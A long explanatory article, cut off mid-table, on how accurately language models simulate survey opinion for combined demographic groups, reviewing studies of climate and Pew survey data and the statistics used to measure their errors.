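# How accurately language models estimate public opinion across combined demographic identities, and what the errors mean for policymakers

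## How a language model is made to answer for a group, and how its error is measured

Large language models are computer programs that predict which words are likely to follow a given text. Since about 2022, social scientists have used them to answer opinion surveys as though they were members of the public. A *simulated respondent* is a language model that a researcher has told to answer a survey question as a person with stated traits, such as a religious 40-year-old white man who lives in the West and identifies as a Republican. *Silicon sampling* is the use of many simulated respondents to replace or supplement a sample of real people.

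Simulated respondents are appealing partly because of their cost and partly because a survey often includes very few people who share several demographic traits. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2023), a survey report by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, is based on interviews with 1,011 US adults and has an average margin of error of 3 percentage points. That is good enough for the *topline*, the result for the whole population, but much less useful for the *crosstabs*, the same result broken down by subgroup. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated respondents with 978 people from a later round of the survey, of whom 105 were Black. If those 105 called themselves very conservative at the same rate as everyone else in the sample, about one in eleven,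 then about ten of them were very conservative, and perhaps five were very conservative men.

Even large survey panels include few people from some *intersectional subgroups*, which are groups defined by two or more traits at once. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) used waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel with about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents, yet they put the number of Black Republicans in a single wave at roughly thirty. A researcher with some computing time can simulate a thousand Black Republicans, but the subgroups for which simulation would be most useful also have the fewest real people to check the answers against.

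### From a real survey to a simulated one

The usual procedure starts from a real survey. Kim and colleagues took each respondent's age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, region and religiosity and wrote them into a *persona prompt*, the text that describes the simulated respondent to the model. One such prompt begins "You are a 40 year old White, non-Hispanic male" and continues with the other traits. The researchers then added one survey question with numbered options and an instruction to reply with only the number. They asked each simulated respondent 20 questions, repeating the persona before each one, and did the same with six models. This gives 117,360 expected answers, each of which can be compared with a real person's answer.

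Small design choices can affect the results. The survey let people answer "don't know", but the models did not have that option. The researchers dropped the 22 respondents who chose it, so the comparison covers only people who gave a substantive answer to every question. They also left respondents' other climate attitudes out of the prompt, because a persona that includes how often someone talks about global warming reveals part of what the researcher is trying to predict.

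The method and its name come from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They worked with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020, and wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in the American National Election Studies, a major academic survey of voters. Their worry was that the people whose writing fills the internet are not a cross-section of the country. Silicon sampling deals with this by borrowing the mix of people from a survey:

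P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is a vote, B is a backstory, and the sum runs over all backstories. The survey supplies P(B), how common each kind of person is. The model supplies P(V | B), how likely that kind of person is to cast that vote. If the model's estimate is wrong, the procedure does not correct it. Argyle and colleagues call the degree to which a model's patterns match those of real groups "algorithmic fidelity".

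GPT-3 did well on the test by Argyle and colleagues. For 2016 it gave an average probability of 0.432 of voting for Donald Trump, compared with 0.477 among the respondents, and the predicted and reported votes correlated at 0.92. Among people who leaned toward neither party, the correlation was only 0.41, and it fell to 0.02 in 2020. The test was fairly easy because the backstories included party and ideology, which strongly predict how an American votes. And although Argyle and colleagues had in mind combinations such as Black immigrants and female Republicans, their tables of vote agreement cover one trait at a time.

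Correcting the mix of people in a simulated sample can make the overall estimate less accurate. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give an example with two groups in which true overall support is 0.50. The simulated sample has too many people from the less favourable group, while the model overestimates support by 10 points in both groups. These errors nearly cancel, giving an overall estimate of 0.52. Correcting the mix leaves only the model's overestimate, so the figure rises to 0.60.

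The best-known objections came from Bisbee and colleagues in 2024. According to Hou and Wang's summary, the model's averages were close to the human ones, but its answers differed from human answers in their spread, in subgroup results, and in regression coefficients, which measure how opinion varies with one trait while the others stay fixed. An analyst who checked only the overall averages would have missed these differences.

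A simulated population can match a survey's overall result closely even when its mix of traits is unrealistic, so a close match is weak evidence that the method represents combined identities well. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) drew each of eight traits separately from that trait's distribution in the 2020 election survey, instead of copying individual respondents. This made the traits independent of one another, so the simulated electorate had many more Black Republicans than the real one. In ten runs, its share for Joe Biden ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents. Personas copied from actual people gave 55.6%, which was less accurate on this one question.

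### Three ways to read out an answer

The most direct method is to have the model answer once as each persona and then count the answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are. At temperature 0, the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time, which hides disagreement within a group. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile support a policy, and the model correctly assigns a 60% probability to support. At temperature 0, nearly every simulated respondent with that profile will support the policy, so the group will look almost unanimous.

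Recent models show a similar problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six models on eight issues, using 640 Korean personas at temperature 0. Each model's error relative to the real population was between 23 and 31 points. It was 31 points for GPT-6-sol and 30 for the older GPT-4.1-mini, so using the newer model did not reduce the error. With American personas, 97 to 100% of GPT-6-sol's simulated respondents gave the same answer on three of five questions. The method of reading out answers probably does not fully explain the failure, because the failure persisted under other response instruments.

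A researcher can instead ask the model for the group's whole distribution of answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives the example of asking how much a group trusts vaccines, with four options from "a lot" to "not at all". The model returns four shares, such as 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models divide 1,000 hypothetical people with the stated traits among the options, which also gives a share for each option.

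The remaining method uses the model's probabilities instead of its printed answer. Before a model prints anything, it computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The researcher records the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the options, such as "A", "B" and "C" or the candidates' names. Argyle and colleagues got their vote figures from the probabilities of the names that could complete "In 2016, I voted for".

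These readouts can give very different error scores for the same model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) scored models by total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change answers for one distribution to match another. GPT-4 averaged 0.229 when asked for a distribution, 0.278 when asked to write out a string of 30 answers, and 0.550 on its option probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 would look worse than that baseline if judged by its option probabilities alone. In a test with a biased coin, the token probabilities were also far off, even when the prompt gave the chance of heads. A stated distribution or a sequence of simulated flips came much closer.

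Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in *Survey Response Generation*, using 32 million simulated answers to US and German political surveys from ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Asking the model for a distribution of answers was the most reliable way to match subgroups, and they advise against using token probabilities. Forcing the model to choose from the valid options worked better for predicting a particular person's answer. However, each subgroup was defined by a single trait, and the largest model was mid-sized by 2025 standards. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) runs the single-answer and distribution prompts side by side, which is safer than relying on one.

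Hou and Wang point out that asking a model for a separate distribution of answers to each question does not show how one person's answers are related. The distributions can give the share of older women who worry about their bills and the share who worry about their jobs, but not the share who worry about both.

### The gap, the variance ratio and the distance

Three measures recur in this research. To compute the first two, the analyst scores the answers to each question from 0 to 1. With K ordered options, option k scores (k − 1)/(K − 1), so three options score 0, 0.5 and 1.

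Gap = average model score − average human score

Variance ratio = variance of model scores ÷ variance of human scores

Total variation distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If 1 means the greatest concern, a positive *gap* means that the model overstates the group's concern. A variance ratio below 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's. In the last formula, pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares choosing option i in the two distributions. The result runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common.

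Rennard and Xypolopoulos work through a real question about how much people worry about paying their bills. The US population splits 0.34 for "a lot", 0.40 for "a little" and 0.26 for "not at all". People earning $100,000 or more split 0.12, 0.43 and 0.45. The differences are 0.22, 0.03 and 0.19. They add up to 0.44, half of which is 0.22. This means about 22% of the high earners would have to change their answers for the group's split to match the country's.

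The same high earners show why one measure is not enough. The two models in this table are imaginary, and "a lot" scores 1.

| High earners on paying bills | A lot | A little | Not at all | Gap | Variance ratio | Distance from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Model A | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.165 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Model B | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.24 |

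Model A answers "a little" for everybody. Model B has a gap of zero but is still wrong about a quarter of the group, a difference that would matter to a welfare office. It predicts twice as many badly worried people as there are and offsets them with too many carefree ones.

A low variance ratio does not establish *compression*, which means making the differences between groups smaller than they are among real people. Total variance combines disagreement among people with the same profile and differences between the averages of different profiles. When each persona gives one fixed reply, the disagreement within a profile is zero, whatever the model has learned about the group. Testing for compression therefore requires comparing the groups themselves. On the bills question, GPT-4o-mini moved high earners in the right direction from its own "average American", but by 0.55 instead of the real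 0.22, which is *exaggeration*. On worry about jobs, real Hispanic respondents differ from the population by 0.23, but the model's Hispanic respondents did not differ from its average American at all.

### How much of the error belongs to the survey

All these measures treat the human survey figure as the truth, but that figure is itself an estimate. If a share p of a group holds some view and a survey samples n of its members at random, the standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5.

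| People in the group | Example | Standard error | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A group with three uncommon traits | 0.158 | ±31 |
| 30 | Black Republicans in one Pew wave | 0.091 | ±18 |
| 105 | Black respondents in the climate sample | 0.049 | ±10 |
| 1,000 | A national sample | 0.016 | ±3 |

Surveys that weight their respondents usually have somewhat larger margins of error than this. The margin is only a rough guide at n = 10, but a model could estimate a group's opinion exactly and still appear to be off by 20 points.

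The *sampling noise floor* is the error that even a perfect simulator would show because each real group is a limited sample. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured it by splitting each group at random into two halves and taking the distance between them. Both halves come from the same group, so any distance is noise. It averaged 0.079 for groups with one trait, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. A perfect simulator scored against the full group should show roughly half these distances, because the full group has twice as many people as each half and only one side of the comparison is noisy. The floor still rises with every added trait, so a study that ignores it will find that models get worse on rarer combinations even if they do not. Using all the available human data partly remedies this. *When Synthetic Users Fail* simulates about 100 respondents per question but always takes the human distributions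 from the full surveys.

Generating more simulated respondents does not reduce a model's bias. The expected squared error of a simulated average is σ²/M + b², where σ² is the variance of the replies, M is their number and b is the model's bias, so more replies shrink only the first term. Hou and Wang take a case in which 45% of people hold a view and the model's rate is 50%. With 100 replies, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true figure 81% of the time. With 1,000 replies it does so 11% of the time, because the interval is narrower but still centred near 50%.

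### Two senses of intersectionality

The legal scholar Crenshaw introduced the word *intersectionality* in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). In one case she discussed, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women argued that the company's seniority system perpetuated past discrimination. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in seniority-based layoffs during a recession. The court was willing to consider a claim of race discrimination or a claim of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". As Crenshaw recounts, it also noted that the company had been hiring women for years before 1964, although the evidence indicated that none of them was Black. Crenshaw objected to what she termed a "single-axis framework", which treats race and gender as separate categories and so overlooks people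 affected by both.

Survey researchers often mean something narrower, namely whether a combined group's opinions differ from the sum of each trait's separate effect. Suppose support for a policy is 3 points above the national average among women and 5 points above it among Black Americans. *Additive composition* would put support among Black women 8 points above the average. Statisticians call any departure from 8 an interaction. Rennard and Xypolopoulos designed their experiment to test whether models add traits together or show *collapse*, answering as if the prompt had named only one or two of the traits.

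The two senses are easy to confuse, but a result about one does not settle the other. Even if Black women's survey answers were perfectly additive, the women laid off by General Motors would have had the same grievance. Rennard and Xypolopoulos write that their own test "neither captures nor contradicts" the structural account.

An auditor who checks a model's error by race and then by gender can miss all of the error in groups that combine the two. The figures below are made up to illustrate this and assume equal numbers of people in each of the four combined groups.

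| Group | Real support | Model's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Black women | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| White men | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| White women | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| All Black respondents | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| All white respondents | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| All men | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All women | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The model's estimate is off by 10 points for every combination of race and gender in the table, yet checking each trait separately shows no error. The model also reverses the gender difference within both races. Real groups are never equal in size, so some of the error would normally appear in the single-trait rows, but it would look smaller than it is. Kim and colleagues report a similar pattern in practice, with errors of opposite sign for Black men and Black women on climate questions.

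Estimates for combined groups are hard to check directly because each group has so few respondents. Splitting 105 Black respondents into men and women leaves about 52 in each group, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. A real 10-point error would then be less than one and a half standard errors from zero, too small to distinguish from chance on a single question.

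## A respondent-by-respondent comparison on American climate opinion

Kim and colleagues built each simulated respondent from a real one, so they could see which kinds of people the models got wrong and in which direction. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the models made American climate opinion look less varied than it is. They also found that simulated women were more concerned than simulated men in every racial group, although the real Black women in the survey were slightly less concerned than the Black men. The models underestimated concern most among very conservative Black men. The finding about gender and race depends on 105 Black respondents, but the one about very conservative Black men probably depends on fewer than ten people.

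### The models, the answers and the scale

Two of the six models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, came from OpenAI. The other four were small open-weight models: Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 14B and Gemma-3 4B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The researchers also wanted to test Google's Gemini, but its safety filters blocked the questions. They collected the answers between September and November 2025, and all six models are now at least a generation old.

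Each model answered each question once per persona, at temperature 0 except for GPT-5, which runs only at temperature 1. The answer options always appeared in the survey's order, so a model's bias toward options in a certain position, such as third, would look like an opinion.

Of the 117,360 expected comparisons, 113,642 were usable. In 3,354 of the others, the survey had no usable answer from the real person. In the remaining 364, a model gave no usable answer to the question of when global warming will start to harm people in the United States. Gemma-3 accounts for 292 of these. On the same question, five of the six models never chose the most concerned option, that people "are being harmed right now", although they overstated concern on most other questions.

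The education labels may also have contributed to the models' errors. The three categories are less than high school, some college, and a bachelor's degree or higher, with none for people whose education ended with a high school diploma. The lowest category contains a third of the sample, so it probably includes many high school graduates. If the personas used the same labels, they wrongly described those graduates as having less than a high school education.

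To find out who the models got wrong, Kim and colleagues took the gap for every answer and fitted a regression:

gap = β₁ × female + β₂ × age + β₃ × race + β₄ × ideology + … + question effect + model effect + error

The remaining traits are education, income, region and religiosity. The question and model effects account for some questions and some models having larger gaps for all respondents. One person's answers serve as the benchmark for up to 120 gaps, so those gaps are not independent, and the standard errors adjust for this.

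According to the methods section, each question is scored from 0 to 1 over its own range of options, but the published numbers don't fit that rule. The question on worry has four options, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.03 steps. Over a range of three steps, the variance would be (1.03/3)² = 0.118, but the paper reports 0.0425, which is (1.03/5)². The researchers seem to have scored every question as though it had six options. Sixteen of the 20 questions have only four, and on those a published gap of 0.03 is really 0.05 of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest. Most of the errors are therefore larger than the published figures suggest, though comparisons between groups still work.

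### Relative errors and actual errors

The simulated respondents were more concerned about the climate than the real ones on 16 of the 20 questions. Averaged over all 20, the models overstated concern by about 0.03 in the paper's units. The regression coefficients do not show this, because each one compares a group's gap (simulated minus real concern) with the gap of a reference group (men, white respondents or political moderates). A group with a negative coefficient has a lower gap than the reference group, but its gap may still be positive.

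Kim and colleagues also ran the regression separately on the human answers and the model answers, which makes the errors easier to interpret. The last column is the model difference minus the human difference, apart from rounding.

| Comparison | Difference among people | Difference in the models | Coefficient for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +0.043 | +0.021 | −0.021 |
| Black and white | +0.025 | +0.055 | +0.030 |
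| Very liberal and moderate | +0.115 | +0.097 | −0.018 |
| Liberal and moderate | +0.091 | +0.061 | −0.029 |
| Conservative and moderate | −0.121 | −0.111 | +0.010 |
| Very conservative and moderate | −0.177 | −0.254 | −0.077 |
| Each step up in income | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.015 |

In the first row, the models got the direction of the gender difference right but estimated it at half its actual size. The paper describes this as an underestimate of women's concern, but the models probably overstated the concern of women, men and liberals. They were too high overall, and a rough calculation puts the average gap at about +0.02 for women and +0.04 for men.

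All six models had a negative coefficient for women, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of something systematic in how companies train language models. That may be right, but the six results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same 978 people. If the women in this sample happened to be unusually concerned, all six coefficients would be lower.

The models differed much more on ideology. Llama-3's coefficient for conservatives was +0.075 and GPT-5's was −0.027. The pooled figure of +0.010 is close to zero partly because errors like these offset each other, so it is a poor guide to any single model's results.

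### Less variation, but mostly within groups

The models shrank the gender difference, but they exaggerated the ideological range and the difference between Black and white respondents. Very conservative people scored 0.177 below moderates, and their simulated counterparts scored 0.254 below. Between the two ends of the ideological scale, the real difference is 0.292 and the simulated one is 0.351. The abstract presents the main finding as compression, with less-concerned groups shown "as more concerned and vice versa", but the least concerned ideological group does not fit this description.

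The models' answers also had 27.9% less variance than people's, averaged over the 20 questions, which is the other evidence for compression. The ratio of model variance to human variance was below 1 on every question except regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant (1.14). It was lowest on whether scientists agree that global warming is happening (0.49).

That average pools the six models, which hides how little some of their answers varied. All 977 of Llama-3's simulated respondents gave the same answer on whether global warming is happening. The pooled ratio for that question is still 0.99, because the other models' answers varied and the models also differed from one another. GPT-4o gave the same answer for 876 respondents on how often they hear about global warming in the media, and the pooled ratio for that question is 0.90. A separate ratio for each model can be calculated from the standard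 deviations in the supplement.

| Model | Average variance ratio over 20 questions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 |

The ratios average 0.57, so a typical single model lost about 43% of the human variance. GPT-5 has the highest ratio, but it was also the only model run at temperature 1, and it sometimes answered 6 to questions with four options. Both would raise its variance.

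Some of the lost variance comes from asking each persona only once, at temperature 0, which removes all disagreement among simulated respondents with the same profile. Among real people, that disagreement makes up most of the variance, since the traits in the regression account for only 23% of the variation in answers to a question. A simulator that always replied with the exact average for each profile would have a variance ratio of roughly 0.23, even though its average for every group would be correct.

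The same traits account for 38% of the variation in the models' answers. Multiplying that by the models' variance ratio, which is 0.57 or 0.72 depending on whether one pools the models, gives 22% to 28% of the human variance. Among people, the traits account for 23%. This rough calculation suggests that demographic differences overall were about as large among the simulated respondents as among the real ones, and that the missing variation was disagreement among people with the same traits.

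The researchers tested the effect of temperature by asking the questions without any persona at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and got almost identical results. However, their main settings also set top-p to 0.1, which limits the model to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 10%. If a question has at most six options and the model puts nearly all its probability on them, the leading option always has more than 10%, so the model always picks it. If top-p stayed at 0.1 during the test, changing the temperature could not have changed the answers. A better test would ask the same persona many times without restricting temperature or top-p, or ask the model for a distribution of answers.

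Kim and colleagues also plot the models' average for each subgroup against the human average. The models' averages tend to be too high for subgroups with low human averages and too low for those with high ones, relative to the survey results. Sampling noise alone would produce some of this pattern, because a small group's average can be unusually low or high partly by chance, and the paper does not subtract this effect.

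### Gender among Black and white respondents

When Kim and colleagues fitted the regression separately by race, the coefficient for women was −0.030 among white respondents and +0.042 among Black respondents. Among Hispanic respondents it was −0.037, but with only 135 people this was not significant at the 5% level. In the models' estimates, women were more concerned than men in all three groups. The real difference was in the same direction among white and Hispanic respondents, but not among Black respondents.

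The next table shows how much data supports each estimate. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors, and the last two head counts are based on the assumption that very conservative people are as common in each racial group as in the whole sample.

| Difference in the gap | People | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative minus moderate | 495 | −0.077 | −0.108 to −0.046 |
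| Women minus men, everyone | 978 | −0.021 | −0.035 to −0.007 |
| Black minus white | 753 | +0.030 | +0.005 to +0.055 |
| Women minus men, white | 648 | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |
| Women minus men, Black | 105 | +0.042 | +0.001 to +0.083 |
| Black gender difference minus white gender difference | 753 | +0.073 | +0.028 to +0.118 |
| Extra gender difference among the very conservative, Black | about 10 | +0.198 | +0.037 to +0.359 |
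| Extra gender difference among the very conservative, Hispanic | about 12 | −0.227 | −0.376 to −0.078 |

The interval for Black respondents barely excludes zero. In another regression that let the gender difference vary with ideology, the estimate for Black moderates was again +0.042, but its standard error rose to 0.030, so the interval included zero.

The evidence for the contrast between the two races is stronger. The regression that tests it directly gives an estimate of +0.073, more than three standard errors from zero. Kim and colleagues call their analyses exploratory, and they did not preregister a plan or correct for multiple comparisons. The regression contains 33 terms in which race interacts with another trait, so the strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, would require a p-value below 0.05/33, or about 0.0015. The p-value for this term is also about 0.0015. The result is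 therefore borderline even under this correction, which makes it the best-supported intersectional finding in the paper.

This finding is about the difference between two gender gaps, but the paper goes further and treats the real gap among Black Americans as reversed, with men more concerned than women. If the simulated gender difference is about 0.02 in every race, as it is overall, then white women in the survey scored about 0.05 above white men, and Black women scored about 0.02 below Black men. The standard error for 105 people would be around 0.024, so the true gap among Black Americans could easily be zero, or women could be slightly more concerned. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the gender gap is smaller among Black Americans than among white Americans and that the models missed this. Earlier survey research cited in the paper makes this claim more plausible, because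 it found that gender predicts support for climate policy differently across racial groups.

A similar problem affects the statement in the paper's discussion that the models underestimated concern among Black men and overestimated it among Black women. The same discussion also states that the models consistently overestimated concern among Black subgroups, which fits the published coefficients better. Those coefficients imply an average gap of about +0.03 or +0.04 for Black men and more than twice that for Black women, so the models probably overstated the concern of both. The reported errors for Black men and women had opposite signs only among the very conservative.

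### The most conservative respondents

The very conservative coefficient, −0.077, is nearly five standard errors from zero and would remain significant after any reasonable correction. It combines groups for which the errors were very different. The average gap was −0.011 for very conservative White respondents, close to accurate, but −0.155 for very conservative Black respondents. Among the latter, the gap was −0.19 for men and +0.05 for women. Among very conservative Hispanic respondents the signs were reversed, with gaps of +0.10 for men and −0.14 for women.

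The supplement has no count of these groups, but the gaps themselves reveal how the ten or so very conservative Black respondents split by gender. If m is the share who are men, then:

−0.19m + 0.05(1 − m) = −0.155

This gives m ≈ 0.85, so the reported gaps imply eight or nine men and one or two women, rather than five of each. The overestimate of "Black very conservative females" is therefore based on one or two people.

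The standard error of 0.082 for this contrast also looks too small. A regression with a separate term for a group fits that group's average exactly. If the group has one member, the term absorbs her average error completely, and the usual formula for clustered standard errors gives zero uncertainty for her. With two members, the formula still understates the uncertainty. The same problem affects the dozen or so very conservative Hispanic respondents, though somewhat less.

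The figure for Black men deserves more attention than the contrast with Black women. An error of −0.19 is large compared with the variation among individuals, and a random sample of eight or nine people would not often produce it by chance. But the authors did not choose this group in advance. They highlight the largest underestimate among 40 combinations of four racial categories, two genders and five ideologies, and the most extreme of 40 noisy figures usually shrinks when someone collects new data. Language models plausibly read "very conservative" too literally when the person is Black, since Black and white Americans may mean different things by the label, but the survey includes too few people in this group to settle the question.

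More data already exist, because the Yale and George Mason programs have run this survey twice a year since 2008, with about a thousand people each time. Ten waves would include roughly 1,000 Black respondents, of whom perhaps 95 would call themselves very conservative. Opinion changes over the five years that ten waves cover, but the researchers could compare each wave with its own simulated respondents.

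### Prompts with one trait

An auditor might try to isolate a model's assumptions about women by telling it only "You are a female". Kim and colleagues tested prompts like this for 100 respondents, first with each of seven traits alone and then with progressively more traits. The table gives the difference in the gap between women and men, and in the gap between Black and white respondents.

| Traits in the persona | Women minus men | Black minus white |
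|---|---|---|
| Full persona | −0.117 | +0.148 |
| Without ideology | −0.135 | −0.020 |
| Without ideology or region | −0.129 | −0.010 |
| Gender, race, income and age | −0.118 | +0.003 |
| Gender, income and age | −0.130 | – |
| Gender and income | −0.143 | – |
| One trait only | +0.135 | −0.076 |

When prompts specified only gender, the models overstated women's concern relative to men's. With one more trait, they understated it, and they continued to do so as more traits were added. The errors for race, region and education also changed direction between the one-trait prompts and the main regression. Anyone who audits a model with one-trait prompts could therefore get the direction of its error wrong for the longer personas that researchers use.

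The paper attributes the gender reversal to an interaction with race, since a model that isn't given a woman's race cannot take it into account. The paper's own table counts against this, because the sign has already changed when the persona includes only gender and income, without race. A likelier explanation is that "You are a female" is such an unusual description of a survey respondent that the word "female" affects the model's answers far more than it does in a fuller profile. The reversal is good evidence against auditing one trait at a time, but weak evidence about how race and gender interact.

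The magnitudes in this table are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The gender figure for the full persona is −0.117 here and −0.021 in the main regression, although both use the same 113,642 answers. Controlling for other traits could account for some of this fivefold difference, but the paper does not explain it, so the signs are safer to use than the magnitudes.

The race column is less stable. The models overstated Black respondents' concern, relative to white respondents', only when the persona included ideology. Without ideology the difference was close to zero, and when the persona included only race, the models understated Black respondents' relative concern. This instability helps explain why these results disagree with the best-known earlier study of climate opinion.

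### The earlier finding about Black Americans

In *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the 2017 and 2021 waves of the survey to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their team included the people who run the survey. One set of personas contained only demographic traits. The other also included how important respondents thought global warming was, how often they discussed it with family and friends, and whether they knew of the scientific consensus.

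Given only demographics, the models predicted that almost all respondents believed global warming is happening, compared with about 73% in the survey, according to George Mason University's summary of the same title (2024). The additional facts brought the simulated distribution much closer to the real one. GPT-4 then predicted individual beliefs and attitudes with 53% to 91% accuracy, depending on the question. The models could reproduce presidential votes from demographics alone.

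However, the additional facts reveal part of the answer. A close fit to people's attitudes also does not guarantee that a simulation is useful for planning a campaign. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, tested three models on 11 climate-psychology interventions, using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models described attitudes reasonably well but did not reliably predict how much the interventions changed them.

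The 2024 study found that the model underestimated how many Black Americans believe global warming is happening, even in the best condition, which used GPT-4 and the additional facts. The abstract of the preprint, *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that models tended to underestimate Black Americans' worry. The published article's abstract refers more broadly to their opinions on global warming.

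Kim and colleagues found the opposite sign for Black respondents, +0.030. They suggest that the overall direction depends on the ratio of men to women in the Black sample. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because two national surveys should not differ that much in their share of Black women, and the 2025 coefficients imply that the models' estimates were on average too high for Black men as well.

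Lee and colleagues compared simulated Black Americans with real ones, whereas the later study's +0.030 compares the error for Black respondents with the error for white respondents. A model's estimates can be too low for Black respondents and still produce a positive figure if they are further below the survey results for white respondents. The earlier underestimate also appeared when GPT-4's personas included how much people discussed global warming and what they knew about the scientific consensus, which the later study deliberately left out. If Black Americans discuss the subject less than white Americans who hold the same beliefs, a model that treats discussion as a sign of belief would guess too low for them. Neither study tests this explanation, and the models and survey years also differed. Giving one current model both kinds of persona for the same respondents would show how much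 of the disagreement comes from the prompt.

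## Controlled experiments on whether models combine identities

Kim and colleagues gave their models nearly every recorded trait at once. A wrong answer for a very conservative Black man could come from the model's errors about Black Americans, conservatives or men, or from how it combined the three traits. To separate these causes, a researcher has to ask one model the same question about Black Americans, Republicans and Black Republicans, and needs real figures for all three groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this in August 2026 for combinations of up to three traits. When a prompt named two traits, the models usually made the same errors as when it named only one of them.

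### The design

The real answers come from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) had turned these polls into a public dataset, OpinionQA, with answer distributions for 60 demographic groups. Each group has only one trait, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos went back to the individual respondents and calculated the distribution for every group of at least 20 people with one, two or three traits. They used age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education, which have 31 values in total, such as "Black" or "Republican", and give 405 pairs and 1,355 triples. Each wave has between 67 and 128 closed questions.

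Eight models then estimated each group's answers by dividing 1,000 hypothetical people among the options. Three were small open-weight models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). The others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The main experiment produced 15.7 million simulated distributions, and the side experiments brought the total to about 21 million. Cost limited testing of the larger models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were tested on only two waves, one about local crime and personal worries and the other about science, and GPT-4o was not tested on three-trait personas.

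### A contest between the sum and a single trait

A model's errors for Black Republicans can help show whether it used race, party or both, which its answer alone does not reveal, because a model tends to make recognisable errors about each group. Suppose it overestimates how many Black respondents agree and how many Republicans disagree, and underestimates how many in each group are unsure. If it uses both traits, it should overestimate both "agree" and "disagree" for Black Republicans. If it uses only party, it should overestimate only "disagree".

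The figures below are made up. Each is the model's share for an option minus the real share.

| Error for | Agree | Unsure | Disagree | Match with the Black Republican error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Republicans | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.99 |
| Sum of the two | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0.93 |
| Black Republicans | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | – |

The last column is the cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two sets of errors and ignores their size:

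cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ ÷ (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

It equals 1 when the two sets are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Here the Republican error matches better than the sum does, so the case counts as collapse. Rennard and Xypolopoulos made this comparison for every pair of traits on every question. For GPT-4o-mini, a single trait's error matched better than the sum 78.4% of the time. For the other seven models, the figure ranged from 75.3% to 81.2%.

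These percentages are hard to interpret alone. Each comparison includes two single-trait candidates but only one additive candidate, so random variation favors the single traits. That variation is large, since repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini on the same wave differed by an average total variation distance of 0.12. About a third of the comparisons also had a margin of less than 0.01.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos dealt with this by building artificial two-trait errors for which they knew the truth. In one set, each error was the sum of GPT-4o-mini's two real single-trait errors plus noise taken from the repeated runs. A single trait still won 40.3% of those contests. In the other set, each error was one single-trait error plus noise, and a single trait won 84.3%, because noise sometimes made the sum look better. A model that combined traits perfectly would therefore score about 40%, and one that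 always dropped a trait would score about 84%. The collapse index places the observed rate between these two points:

(78.4 − 40.3) ÷ (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

An index of 0 means perfect addition, and 1 means complete collapse. The table shows the index recalculated with each model's own noise, which gives GPT-4o-mini an index of 0.86.

| Model | Two traits: one trait wins | Index | Three traits: full sum wins | Index |
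|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% | 0.94 |
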